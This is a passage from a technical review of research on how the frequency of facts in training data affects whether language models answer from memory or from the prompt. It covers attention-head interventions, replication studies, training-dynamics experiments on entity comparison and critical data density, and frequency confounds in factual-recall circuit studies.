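Missing knowledge might explain some of the frequency effect, since a model can't prefer Warsaw if it never learned that Warsaw is Poland's capital, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. Fouilhé and colleagues found that models at least as large as Pythia-1.4B name at least 85% of capitals correctly when the prompt contains no conflicting answer. Even if all the missing capitals belonged to the rarest countries, they would fill only the lowest one and a half of ten bins. In Pythia-1.4B, the share of memorized answers still rose from 15% in the third bin to 67% in the tenth.

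### Memory heads and in-context heads

To find out which components favour which answer, Yu and colleagues used head attribution. They multiplied each head's output by the model's output vector for a token, which gives the head's direct contribution to that token's logit:

score of a head = (head's output) · (vector for "Warsaw" − vector for "London")

A positive score means the head favours the memorized answer. Yu and colleagues calculated this score for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory. They chose one memory head, number 7 in layer 15, and one in-context head in layer 19. They then multiplied the value vectors of one head at a time by a factor α and ran the model again.

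Suppose the logit for Warsaw is 2 higher than the logit for London, and the memory head alone contributes that difference. With α = 0, the head is off and the two cities are tied. With α = −0.7, the head contributes −1.4 to the difference, and London becomes about four times as probable as Warsaw, as long as the contributions of later layers don't change.

On the full set of prompts, scaling the memory head by a negative factor raised in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorized answers from 43% to 4%. It also removed the effect of frequency, so the model copied the city about equally often in every bin. Strengthening the in-context head raised in-context answers by only 12 percentage points, and frequency still mattered. Increasing memorized answers was harder, and the highest rate reached was 50%.

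These results are weaker evidence of a dedicated memory component than they look. A negative factor reverses the head's contribution instead of removing it, so the 86.2% doesn't show how much the model normally depends on that head. The intervention also increased the number of replies that began by restating "The capital of" and the country, from 7,961 to 57,440. A model that repeats the prompt's opening sentence will usually repeat the city in it too, so the intervention may have strengthened copying in general as well as weakening recall of the capital.

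The head is also not specific to memory. It seems to deal with geography, since the tokens it promotes most strongly include "Italian", "Naples" and "Athens". When Yu and colleagues applied the same factors to facts about companies, people and other subjects, both stored answers and answers from the prompt became rarer, and the model gave irrelevant answers more often. A different head, in layer 11, had a similar effect on the capitals but promoted no recognizable group of words.

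*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) extends the approach to sets of memory and context heads in later layers. It reports that pruning the memory heads makes models rely on the prompt, while pruning the context heads makes them rely on memory. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role can depend on the prompt. In Gemma-2B, switching off one influential head raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 when the false claim was a single sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when a coherent passage supported the claim. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way.

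Interventions that work separately can also interfere with each other. When the prompt contained a coherent false passage, changing the best head raised the probability of the memorized answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and changing the best three raised it to 0.24, but changing the best ten raised it to only 0.14. So "memory head" describes what a head does on one kind of prompt.

### The 2026 re-examination

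Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models with 47,299 prompts about 218 countries, adding larger Pythia models and two newer families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3. Because the newer models' training text is secret, they used a word-frequency score as a proxy for how often each country appears in it. They counted a model as supporting the original finding if the rank correlation between a country's score and its share of memorized answers was at least 0.3, and if that share was at least 5 points higher for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth.

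By this standard, 17 of the 31 models supported it, including every Pythia model except the smallest. The others differed in what they did instead:

| Model | Memorized answers, rarest tenth | Memorized answers, most frequent tenth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.8% | 67.1% | 0.57 |
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
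| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6% | 93.4% | −0.04 |

Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations for the missing effect in the large Qwen3 models. The models may have trained on so much text (36 trillion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion) that they learned even rarely mentioned countries well, or the proxy may not match their training text. Neither explanation is enough alone, because the smaller Qwen3 base models also trained on 36 trillion tokens and show some of the strongest correlations. The amount of text could explain the missing effect only in combination with model size.

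For some models, the test also had little room to detect an effect. Qwen3-14B almost always copied the city from the prompt, so its share of memorized answers could hardly vary with frequency. The Ministral model gave the memorized answer at least 80% of the time in every tenth but the rarest. Qwen3-Base-14B is the clearest exception, since it gave memorized answers 21% to 32% of the time in every tenth, with no upward trend.

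Qwen3-14B could still recall the capitals, since its preference for the memorized answer rose from 0% to 95% when the question ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of the original wording. Putting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's preference for the in-context answer from 29% to 93%, but lowered that preference by up to 39 points in other model families. A single wording therefore can't show how much a model relies on memory, and the frequency results all come from the original wording.

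The effect of size held up only on average. Across the 31 models, size and memorized answers had a rank correlation of 0.48 for capitals. But Pythia-2.8B, the largest Pythia model in the 2023 study, had the highest rate of memorized answers in its family, at about 64%, compared with 34% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 44% for the 12-billion one. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't repeat the head-scaling experiment, so there is no comparable test of single heads in the newer models.

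### Familiar names in reasoning questions

The capitals experiment tests which of two ready answers a model gives. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested whether familiarity also affects reasoning about a text. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions for each. They then made ten versions of each introduction with invented names, dates and numbers, following rules that kept the text consistent. For example, if the original says that fourteen casualties include nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also have to add up.

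Some answers were stated in the text, but others required a further step. One question asks how many years passed between events in 1938 and 1949, and the answer, 11, appears nowhere in the article, so a model could not copy it. Models were instructed to use only the document.

All nine models did better on the real articles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, and the other models fell by 1.3 to 5.3 points. On reasoning questions whose answers changed along with the names and numbers, every model did significantly worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 points.

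If the models had been recalling stored answers instead of reasoning, their mistakes on the invented articles should often have matched the answers for the real ones. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of their mistakes on these questions did. Invented names might have failed to trigger the stored facts, so Tighidet and colleagues also kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. In the four models they tested this way, the rate was still 2.0% to 3.2%. So familiar content helps the models, but rarely by supplying the final answer. It may help them keep track of who is who. Invented names such as "Velanthor" probably also split into more tokens, which could make them harder to process even if stored facts play no part.

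Tighidet and colleagues could check whether the gap depends on frequency for OLMo-3-7B-Think, because its training text is public. For each article, they averaged the training-text counts of the names they had replaced, then correlated the logarithm of this average with the loss of accuracy. If exposure to a name strengthens its advantage, accuracy should fall more on articles with more frequent names. The correlation was −0.103, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.252 to 0.028, so there was no clear relation.

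This is a weak test of frequency. The articles all cover famous subjects, which narrows the range of counts. The most common name also largely determines an average over many names. If 39 names appear 1,000 times each and one appears ten million times, the average is about 251,000, which is far from the count of any name. The gap also reflects changes to numbers as well as names. On questions whose answers stayed the same, replacing only the names lowered this model's score by 1.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

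### Why the two results may differ

In the capitals experiment, the model has a stored answer that competes with the one in the prompt, and frequency plausibly makes that stored answer stronger. The model has no stored answers about invented people, so nothing competes with an article about them. The gap in MemoReason measures how much familiar content helps a model follow a text. A name may only need to reach a certain level of familiarity to help, and more occurrences in the pretraining data might make no difference after that.

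Competition can't be the whole explanation. When Tighidet and colleagues kept the real names and changed the numbers, the models still rarely gave the stored answers, even though these contradicted the text. The instructions and the length of the text probably matter too. The capitals prompt has no instruction about whether to believe the false claim, while MemoReason's prompt includes an instruction to rely on the document. Fouilhé and colleagues found that replacing the one-sentence claim with a coherent passage made all 31 models give the in-context answer more often.

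The two studies also measure frequency differently. The capitals experiment compares prompts by how often one country is mentioned, from obscure territories to China, while MemoReason gives each article a single average count. Testing both kinds of question on the same entities would show how much of the difference in results comes from the task and how much from the measurement.

### Learning to use the prompt or the weights

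Neither experiment changed the training text, so neither can show that frequency causes a model to rely on one source over the other. Researchers have tested this in small transformers they trained themselves. They distinguish in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in the prompt, from in-weights learning, in which it uses information stored in its weights.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a transformer on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by one more character to label. In most sequences, the last character had appeared three times before, so the model could copy its label. The model could also memorize the labels, because every character kept the same one throughout training. The researchers then tested whether the model used the prompt by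 giving it new characters with random labels, and tested its memory with known characters that were missing from the prompt.

Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. When all the characters were equally common, no model did well at both. Chan, Santoro and colleagues then made each character's frequency proportional to 1 / rank^a, a general form of Zipf's law. At a = 1, roughly the value for natural language, the model could use the prompt and had also memorized the ten most common characters. It did not memorize the rare ones at any value of a.

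Whether a model learns to use the prompt also depends on its design. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one step at a time, didn't learn to do so from the same data. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) finds that a simplified version of Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer, can learn to. But it goes through a long phase of memorizing if its gates, which control how much it retains from earlier steps, are strong at the start of training.

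Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, explain the division with a model that chooses, for each input, whichever source it expects to have the lower error. With C possible labels, the extra error from relying on the weights after N occurrences of an input is about

(C − 1) / 2 · ln(N) / N

For ten labels, the error from relying on the weights is 1.04 after 10 occurrences, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. The error from relying on the prompt doesn't shrink as occurrences increase, because it depends on how many irrelevant examples the prompt contains. If that error is 0.1 and the weights could eventually give perfect answers, the weights become the better source after about 250 occurrences. Frequent items reach that count early in training, while rare ones reach it late or never.

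The same reasoning explains why in-context learning can fade with longer training, as more items pass the threshold. The strategy that replaces it sometimes still depends on the prompt. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a hybrid in which the model relies on its weights to match a character with its label, but succeeds only if the correct label also appears somewhere in the prompt.

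Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, came closer to the capitals experiment by training eight-layer transformers on short biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each document described three people twice, so a model could copy a birth date from the earlier description or recall it. When the two descriptions always agreed in training, copying always gave the right answer, so the models followed the prompt even when it contradicted a fact they had learned well.

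Changing 1% of the facts in the earlier descriptions was enough to shift the models towards answering from memory. If everyone appeared equally often, the models also largely lost the ability to use the prompt for new people, and their accuracy on them fell to 31.5%. When frequencies followed Zipf's law, that accuracy stayed at 84%. These models came to answer from memory for the most frequent 5% of people but continued to follow the prompt for the rarest 5%. This difference didn't appear when the frequencies were skewed but no facts were changed.

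Here frequency affects whether a model uses its stored answer or the one in the prompt, but only when copying from the prompt sometimes gives a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also found that the models could recall some facts about rare people but still followed the prompt when it contradicted those facts. So a model that answers London because the prompt says so may still have stored Warsaw.

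## How the frequency distribution of training data selects a mechanism

Training models on altered text, as Kim and colleagues did, can also show when a model uses a heuristic instead of a rule. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" The proper way to answer is to retrieve both areas and compare them, but a model can instead use the frequency heuristic and name the country that appeared more often in its training data.

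### Three ways to choose between France and Brazil

Brazil covers 8.51 million square kilometres and France 552,000, but OLMo 2's training text mentions France about 211.5 million times and Brazil only 67.3 million times. To separate the possible strategies, the researchers asked each question in both orders:

| Strategy | Answer to "France and Brazil" | Answer to "Brazil and France" |
|---|---|---|
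| Name the more frequent country | France | France |
| Name the first country | France | Brazil |
| Name the last country | Brazil | France |
| Compare the areas | Brazil | Brazil |

A single pair proves little, so they used thousands of pairs and fitted a logistic regression to the model's choices at each checkpoint:

P(model picks A) = σ(b + w₁ · log(count of A / count of B) + w₂ · log(area of A / area of B))

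A is the first country in the question, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The counts cover only the text the model was trained on up to that checkpoint. The constant b measures a preference for the first or last position, because every pair appears in both orders and any preference for a particular country cancels out. Chan and colleagues also tried other features, such as population, but these three gave the best fit.

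A feature's drop-one score is how many percentage points less accurately the regression predicts the model's choices, right or wrong, without that feature. The score can understate how much a model relies on a feature, because frequency and area are correlated (0.62 across countries, on logarithmic scales). If both are roughly normally distributed on those scales, the more frequent country is also the larger one in about 71% of pairs. A model that always named the more frequent country would therefore answer about 71% of the questions correctly, and area alone would predict about 71% of its choices. Even for this model, the drop-one score for frequency couldn't exceed about 29 points.

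### Training with more or less of the task

Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters, built like the smallest GPT-2, on two passes through about a billion tokens of OLMo 2's training text. Models this small don't learn the task from natural text alone. The researchers therefore replaced part of the text with sentences that name two countries and state which has the larger area, in the same wording as the test. They varied the share of these sentences:

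| Share of task sentences | Frequency dominates | Position dominates | Area matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Early, with a peak at step 200 | Until the end | Never |
| 0.01% | Same | Until the end | Never |
| 0.1% | Same | For a shorter time | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Same | Never | Within the first 1,000 steps |

The critical density, below which the model never learns the task, is therefore between 0.01% and 0.1% for a run of this length (7,560 steps). The frequency phase looked the same in all four runs and had faded by step 1,000. Its observed peak was at step 200, the earliest checkpoint, so the real peak may have come sooner.

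The frequency phase probably comes from the natural text, since the task sentences made no difference to it. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn frequent tokens much earlier than rare ones. A model that has learned little except which words are common will prefer "France" to "Brazil" in almost any sentence, without having connected fame with size.

The success at 1% could have been memorization, because at about 20 tokens per sentence, 1% is some 500,000 comparisons in each pass, and there are only 23,220 pairs of countries. Chan and colleagues therefore trained another model at 1% but left a random fifth of the pairs out of the task sentences. Area came to predict the model's choices on these 4,644 pairs about as well as on the pairs that were included.

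A table of pairs can't explain this. But the model could have worked out a ranking from the other comparisons each country appeared in, rather than learning the areas from natural text. It would then store one position per country and use a shared procedure to compare any two. The test covered only the model at 1%, so it doesn't show how the model at 0.1% solved the task.

### Zipfian and uniform counts

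In natural text, country names roughly follow Zipf's law. To test whether this distribution causes the frequency phase, Chan and colleagues kept the share of task sentences at 0.1% and evened out the counts in the natural text, in the task sentences, or in both. The most common country had 6,800 times as many mentions as the rarest when both counts were Zipfian, and 11 times as many when both were uniform.

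For comparisons of area and economic output, the frequency phase was strong whenever the natural text was Zipfian. It was much weaker with uniform natural text and almost disappeared when the task sentences were uniform too. The correct strategy appeared earliest and most strongly when both were uniform. For people's birth years, the task sentences mattered more, perhaps because natural text mentions individual people much less often than countries.

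The researchers retrained the models on altered text, so this is causal evidence, but part of the result is unavoidable. If all countries are equally common, the model can't favor a more frequent one. The faster learning is more informative, though uniform text could cause it in two ways, by removing a misleading cue and by giving the model more practice with countries that are normally rare.

Resampling also changes the topics of the text. To even out the counts, the researchers might have to drop passages about United States politics and add passages about fruit in Madagascar. They had no way to control for such changes. Nadkarni and colleagues warned that replacing documents can have the same side effect.

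Even late in training, the models trained on Zipfian text were still more accurate when the larger country was also the more common one. The comparison therefore doesn't seem to have completely replaced the heuristic, and both may contribute to the answer.

An uneven distribution can also speed up learning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on biographies of invented people. The models quickly learned which birthplaces and employers were common, then made no progress for a while before learning facts about individuals. During this plateau, they developed the attention patterns that retrieve information from a person's name. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the new model learned without a plateau.

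Zucchet and colleagues report that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, but that the models then learned the rare people more slowly. Chan and colleagues cite this work as finding the reverse, that balanced data shortens the plateau. The experiments on invented people needn't conflict with the country comparisons. An invented person's birthplace has nothing to do with how often the person appears, so uneven counts provide no misleading cue, and the model can start learning retrieval early from the few common people. In the country comparisons, uneven counts provide a heuristic that is usually right.

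### OLMo 2 from 1 to 32 billion parameters

Chan and colleagues then applied their regression to checkpoints of four OLMo 2 models, which had ordinary training without added task sentences. The results for country areas were:

| Model | Accuracy after 17 billion tokens | After about 50 billion | At the end (4–5 trillion) | Area becomes the main predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 63% | 57% | 61% | Never |
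| 7B | 68% | 51% | 65% | Never |
| 13B | 68% | 53% | 74% | At about 1 trillion tokens |
| 32B | 62% | 58% | 85% | At about 400 billion tokens |

In all four models, answers depended first on frequency and later on position. This shift may explain why accuracy fell early in training. A model that chooses purely by position gets exactly half the answers right, since every question appears in both orders, while the frequency heuristic gets about 71%. The 13B model's final accuracy of 74% is barely higher than the heuristic's, so that accuracy alone doesn't show that it learned to compare areas.

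The 32B model was tested on nine comparisons, including the release years of films and the endowments of universities. Each had two versions, one asking for the larger item and one for the smaller. After 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent answer is usually wrong. At that stage the model seems to have named the more frequent item whichever one the question asked for. Some comparisons skipped a phase, but the phases mostly came in the same order.

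During the position phase, the effect of the order of the options could be extreme. After 84 billion tokens, when asked which of two people was born more recently, the 32B model named the person listed second in both orders for 72.5% of pairs. By the end of this stage of training, it named the larger country in both orders for 78.1% of pairs.

The OLMo 2 results are observational, because nobody changed the training text. The regression also describes the models' answers rather than their circuits. Area would predict choices well even for a model that just sorted countries into huge, medium and tiny. And when area doesn't predict a model's choices, the model may still encode the areas.

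### Models that know the values but don't use them

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested whether models use the numerical values they know when making comparisons. They asked ten fully trained models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to compare quantities such as the lengths of rivers and the heights of buildings, and separately asked for each value. Ranking each pair by the separate values gave the right order much more often than the models' direct answers did. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave better values than some much larger models but did worse at the comparisons.

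The scoring slightly favoured the separate values, because the researchers took the number closest to the truth when a reply contained several. Still, the result suggests that OLMo 2 7B, one of the ten models, may contain more information about countries' areas than its comparisons show.

Fame and size often go together, since people remember Mount Everest because it is the highest mountain. Lehmann and colleagues therefore selected questions in which the possible cues varied independently, and calculated a risk ratio for each:

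risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer / accuracy when it favours the wrong one

Order was the strongest shortcut in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity, measured by page views, and about 1.05 to 1.15 for association with words such as "longest". In the largest models, the ratio for the model's own values reached about 1.5. The strength of the order shortcut agrees with OLMo 2's training history, in which position became more important than frequency.

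Larger models also seemed to use their values more selectively. In OLMo 2, Qwen3 and the other families, the researchers compared cases where a model followed its own values against the cues with cases where it followed the cues against its values. The two values were further apart in the first kind of case, by about 0.79 standard deviations in models with 32 billion parameters but only about 0.04 in models with 1 billion. Following the values is safer when they are far apart, because even rough estimates then give the right order.

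Letting Qwen3 models write out their reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points. But in many of the responses that Lehmann and colleagues read, the answer seemed to be fixed before the model produced any numbers.

### Why learning can require a critical density

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, offer an explanation for such thresholds. They treat a model's capacity as a limited budget that training spends wherever it reduces the average loss most. Storing one bit about a fact reduces the loss in proportion to f, the fact's share of the training text. Spending the same bit on general web text also helps, but less so in a larger model, which has already learned the more useful patterns. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as M^(−α), a fact is worth storing only when f exceeds a threshold:

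f* ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Estimated from the loss on web text, α is about 0.283. The exponent is 1 + α, or 1.283, so a model ten times as large should be able to learn facts that are about 19 times as rare. In experiments with invented biographies, the measured exponent was 1.152, which makes the factor about 14.

The thresholds were sharp. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 invented people when their biographies made up 25% of the text or less, but it began to learn about them above 30%. At 20%, it still knew almost nothing after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. A fact's share of the text can therefore matter more than its count, which is what most studies of pretraining frequency report.

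Gu and colleagues also found a threshold for calculating the slope of a line between two points. This task has nearly 100 million possible inputs, far too many for the models to store separately. An abrupt start to learning is therefore compatible with either lookup or a rule.

Their theory describes the best use of capacity, but not how training arrives at it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied that process. In their simplified model, each task consists of features, and the value of a feature is

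value = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and in both the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by frequency, the common task's features have values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature has a value of 0.05. A network with room for four features would use all of them for the common task, and the rare task would get one only if there were room for a fifth.

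They then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on natural text with two artificial tasks mixed in. One was to compare tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions of these tasks. These models also solved problems held out from training, so they hadn't just memorized the examples.

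The spacing of examples also mattered. Some models received one example in every batch of training text, while others received 100 examples in every hundredth batch. The total was the same, but the models with longer gaps learned less well. Huang and colleagues explain this as a cycle of updating and forgetting. A small model learns a little from each rare example, then loses it as frequent material changes the same weights. A larger model soon learns the frequent tasks well enough that they hardly change its weights any more.

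Measurements during training support this. The researchers compared the weight changes produced by ordinary text with those that would improve the comparison task. A similarity of zero means that the two don't interfere. The similarity averaged almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model but fluctuated widely around 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model.

Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization can be a step towards generalization, because a model that retains its examples for longer can combine what it learns from them. The spacing experiment supports the claim that retention helps, but it doesn't show that the model retains memorized answers. The model could instead be retaining a weak version of the rule.

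### Many different cases or many repetitions

A longer training text can contain more distinct cases, more repetitions of the same cases, or both. If the length is fixed, adding distinct cases leaves room for fewer repetitions. Variety and repetition can push a model towards different mechanisms.

Country comparisons show why. A table with the answer for every pair needs one bit per pair. A ranking of K countries needs only log₂(K!) bits, plus a procedure for comparing two positions:

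| Countries | Table of pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 bits | 7 bits |
| 216 | 23,220 bits | about 1,370 bits |

With five countries, the ranking saves fewer bits than the comparison procedure requires, but with 216 it saves almost 22,000, so greater variety favours the rule. Repeating the same few pairs favours storage, because each table entry reduces the loss every time its pair appears.

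The argument applies only if there is a rule to learn. One invented person's birthplace doesn't help predict another's, so adding people only gives the model more facts to store in its limited capacity. Gu and colleagues found that a model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies mixed into web text. When they kept a random half of the biographies and repeated each one more often, the model learned 37% of all the original facts, but when they kept 62.5%, it learned almost nothing.

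The task-density runs by Chan and colleagues changed variety and repetition together. At a share of 0.01%, the task sentences provide about 5,000 comparisons per pass, which cover at most about a fifth of the pairs. At 1%, they can cover far more pairs and also repeat them. The critical density might therefore depend on the number of distinct pairs, the number of repetitions, or the total number of comparisons.

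Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, varied type frequency (the number of distinct cases) and token frequency (how often cases are repeated) separately. The Tolerance Principle, a theory by the linguist Charles Yang, holds that learners adopt a rule for N distinct cases if it has no more than N / ln N exceptions. For 16 cases, the limit is 5.8. In an earlier experiment, 14-month-old infants learned a word-order rule from 16 sentences when five were exceptions, but not when six were. According to the theory, only type frequency affects whether learners adopt the rule.

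Friedman and colleagues trained BabyBERTa, a small model that fills in missing words, on sentences in which three invented words appear and then return in a different order. They tested it on new words. Without any exceptions in the training sentences, the results were:

| Distinct sentences | Repetitions | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | No learning |
| 4,000 | 4 | 16,000 | No learning |
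| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | Some learning |
| 4,000 | 10 | 40,000 | Substantial learning |
| 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 | About the same |

The model's success correlated with the total number of sentences it was trained on, not the number of distinct ones. As exceptions increased, accuracy fell gradually, with no significant jump at the limit the theory predicts.

This counts against the idea that type frequency alone determines whether a model learns a rule, but the models may just have needed more training. BabyBERTa updated its weights after every 16 sentences, so the runs that showed no learning had at most 1,000 updates, while those that showed learning had at least 1,250. Variety might matter more once a model has had enough updates to learn either the rule or the individual sentences. Friedman and colleagues don't rule out a role for type frequency. In Kapatsinski's GPT-2 experiment, which lasted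 up to 40 passes, the number of distinct contexts did make a difference.

Natural text offers only indirect evidence. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on speech to children with models trained on Wikipedia. In German, the frequencies of the subject and verb had more influence on sentence preferences in the models trained on speech to children. The paper suggests that this is because such speech uses fewer different words for its length, so a model can rely more on memorization. But the two kinds of text differ in many other ways.

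### Switching back and forth during training

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (May 2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues found that models can switch back from rules to heuristics during training, although the phases in the country comparisons might suggest a steady move toward rules. They followed two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Apertus, another open model, through training. One of their prompts contains three solved subtractions and additions with the answers 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it calculates.

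On such prompts, OLMo 3 32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar reversals occurred on other tests where a tempting pattern conflicts with the right answer, while accuracy on ordinary benchmarks changed smoothly. One further training step hardly changed the answers, so the reversals weren't just noise from the latest step. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints made the swings smaller but didn't remove them.

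Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training text determines which kind prevails. In a small test, they selected text from periods when the model had moved towards calculating and from periods when it had moved towards following the pattern, then continued training on each selection separately. In both cases, the model's behaviour kept moving in the same direction as in the periods the text came from.

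This supports a role for the data, but the overall frequency distribution is unlikely to explain the switches. The training text was in random order, so common words and facts should appear about equally often throughout. The cause would have to be rarer material, or the way particular documents affect a model that is close to switching. The evidence for separate circuits also comes from the models' outputs.

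The whole model also does not switch at once. Whether a checkpoint followed the prompt's reversed labels when classifying the sentiment of reviews was almost uncorrelated with whether it did so when classifying the topics of articles. The phases in OLMo 2 may also be less orderly than they appear from widely spaced checkpoints. The 13B model's accuracy on country areas fell from 72% after 504 billion tokens to 62% after 697 billion, then rose to 68% after a trillion.

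## How frequency distorts accounts of factual-recall circuits

Researchers who study factual recall usually take facts a model gets right, trace what happens inside the model for each one, and average the results. They seldom check how often those facts appear in the training text. If frequent facts are both easier to get right and more likely to come from memory, the average may reflect the choice of facts as much as how models recall them.

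Frequency is then a confound, a factor that varies along with the one under study and could produce the same result. One way it can mislead is by influencing both whether an answer is correct and how the model reaches it, so that comparing right answers with wrong ones partly means comparing famous subjects with obscure ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual questions. They sorted the wrong answers by blocking attention to the subject and measuring how much the model's output changed. If it changed more than it did on average for correct answers, they attributed the error to an association with the subject, as when a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. The mix of answers varied greatly with page views:

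| Answer | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, through an association with the subject | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, without such an association | 94% | 34% |

Correct answers and association errors looked much alike inside the model. The model used attention similarly for both, partly because of how the researchers sorted the errors, but corrupting the subject's own vector also strongly affected both. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states indicate whether it is recalling something, but not whether the answer is true.

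A classifier that seems to detect recall may partly detect fame. A small classifier using the model's last-token state scored 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) at telling correct answers from errors that involved no association. Page views alone scored 0.87 on the same task, but did no better than chance (0.48) at telling correct answers from association errors, since both mostly concern famous subjects.

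A model can also use frequency to choose its answer, as when OLMo 2 named whichever of two countries was mentioned more often as the larger one. In factual recall, a model might give the United States as a person's country only because it is a common answer. Comparing equally famous subjects doesn't remove this problem, so researchers also need facts for which the common answer is wrong.

### Keeping only the correct answers

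Frequency can mislead even without any comparison, because dropping the wrong answers changes which facts remain. Suppose a dataset contains 200 frequent facts, of which a model gets 90% right, and 800 rare ones, of which it gets 20% right. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Facts | Number | Share of dataset | Correct | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 200 | 20% | 180 | 53% |
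| Rare | 800 | 80% | 160 | 47% |

Suppose also that restoring a middle MLP block recovers 10 percentage points of the answer's probability for frequent facts and 2 points for rare ones, whether or not the model answers correctly. The average recovery is 3.6 points over the whole dataset but 6.2 over the correct answers. The 6.2-point average matches neither group, and it would change if the model answered more rare facts correctly, even if restoring the block still had the same effect on each fact.

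Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula for this kind of gap:

average over correct answers − average over all answers = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

A is the quantity the researcher measures, C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Cov is their covariance. In the example, the covariance is 0.896 and the model is right 34% of the time, so the gap is 0.896 / 0.34 = 2.6 points. The gap disappears only if A and C are uncorrelated. Pan and Pan studied written reasoning rather than factual recall. They edited a step in a model's reasoning on arithmetic problems and checked whether the final answer changed as it should. For the model GLM-5.3, keeping only problems it had originally solved raised the share of answers that changed correctly by 7.4 points.

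Filtering also changes the mix of memorized and guessed answers that remain. Suppose a cue, such as the sound of a name, gives the right answer for one in nine of the facts the model hasn't memorized, whether frequent or rare. To get 160 rare facts right, the model must have memorized 80 and guessed the other 80. To get 180 frequent facts right, it must have memorized about 177 and guessed two or three. Guesses make up half of the correct answers about rare facts, but just over 1% of those about frequent facts.

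In this example, the model could recall all memorized facts in the same way, but a researcher who traced the two groups would find different circuits and might conclude that it recalls rare facts differently. Pan and Pan discuss a general form of this problem, known as collider bias. Memory and a cue may be unrelated across all questions but become linked among correct answers, because a correct answer that didn't come from memory must have come from the cue.

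### The CounterFact prompts

The standard account of factual recall is that middle MLP blocks retrieve facts at the subject's last token. Much of the research behind it uses a sample of this kind, the 1,209 prompts from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that many of these prompts have obscure subjects and that the model may be using heuristics to complete many of them.

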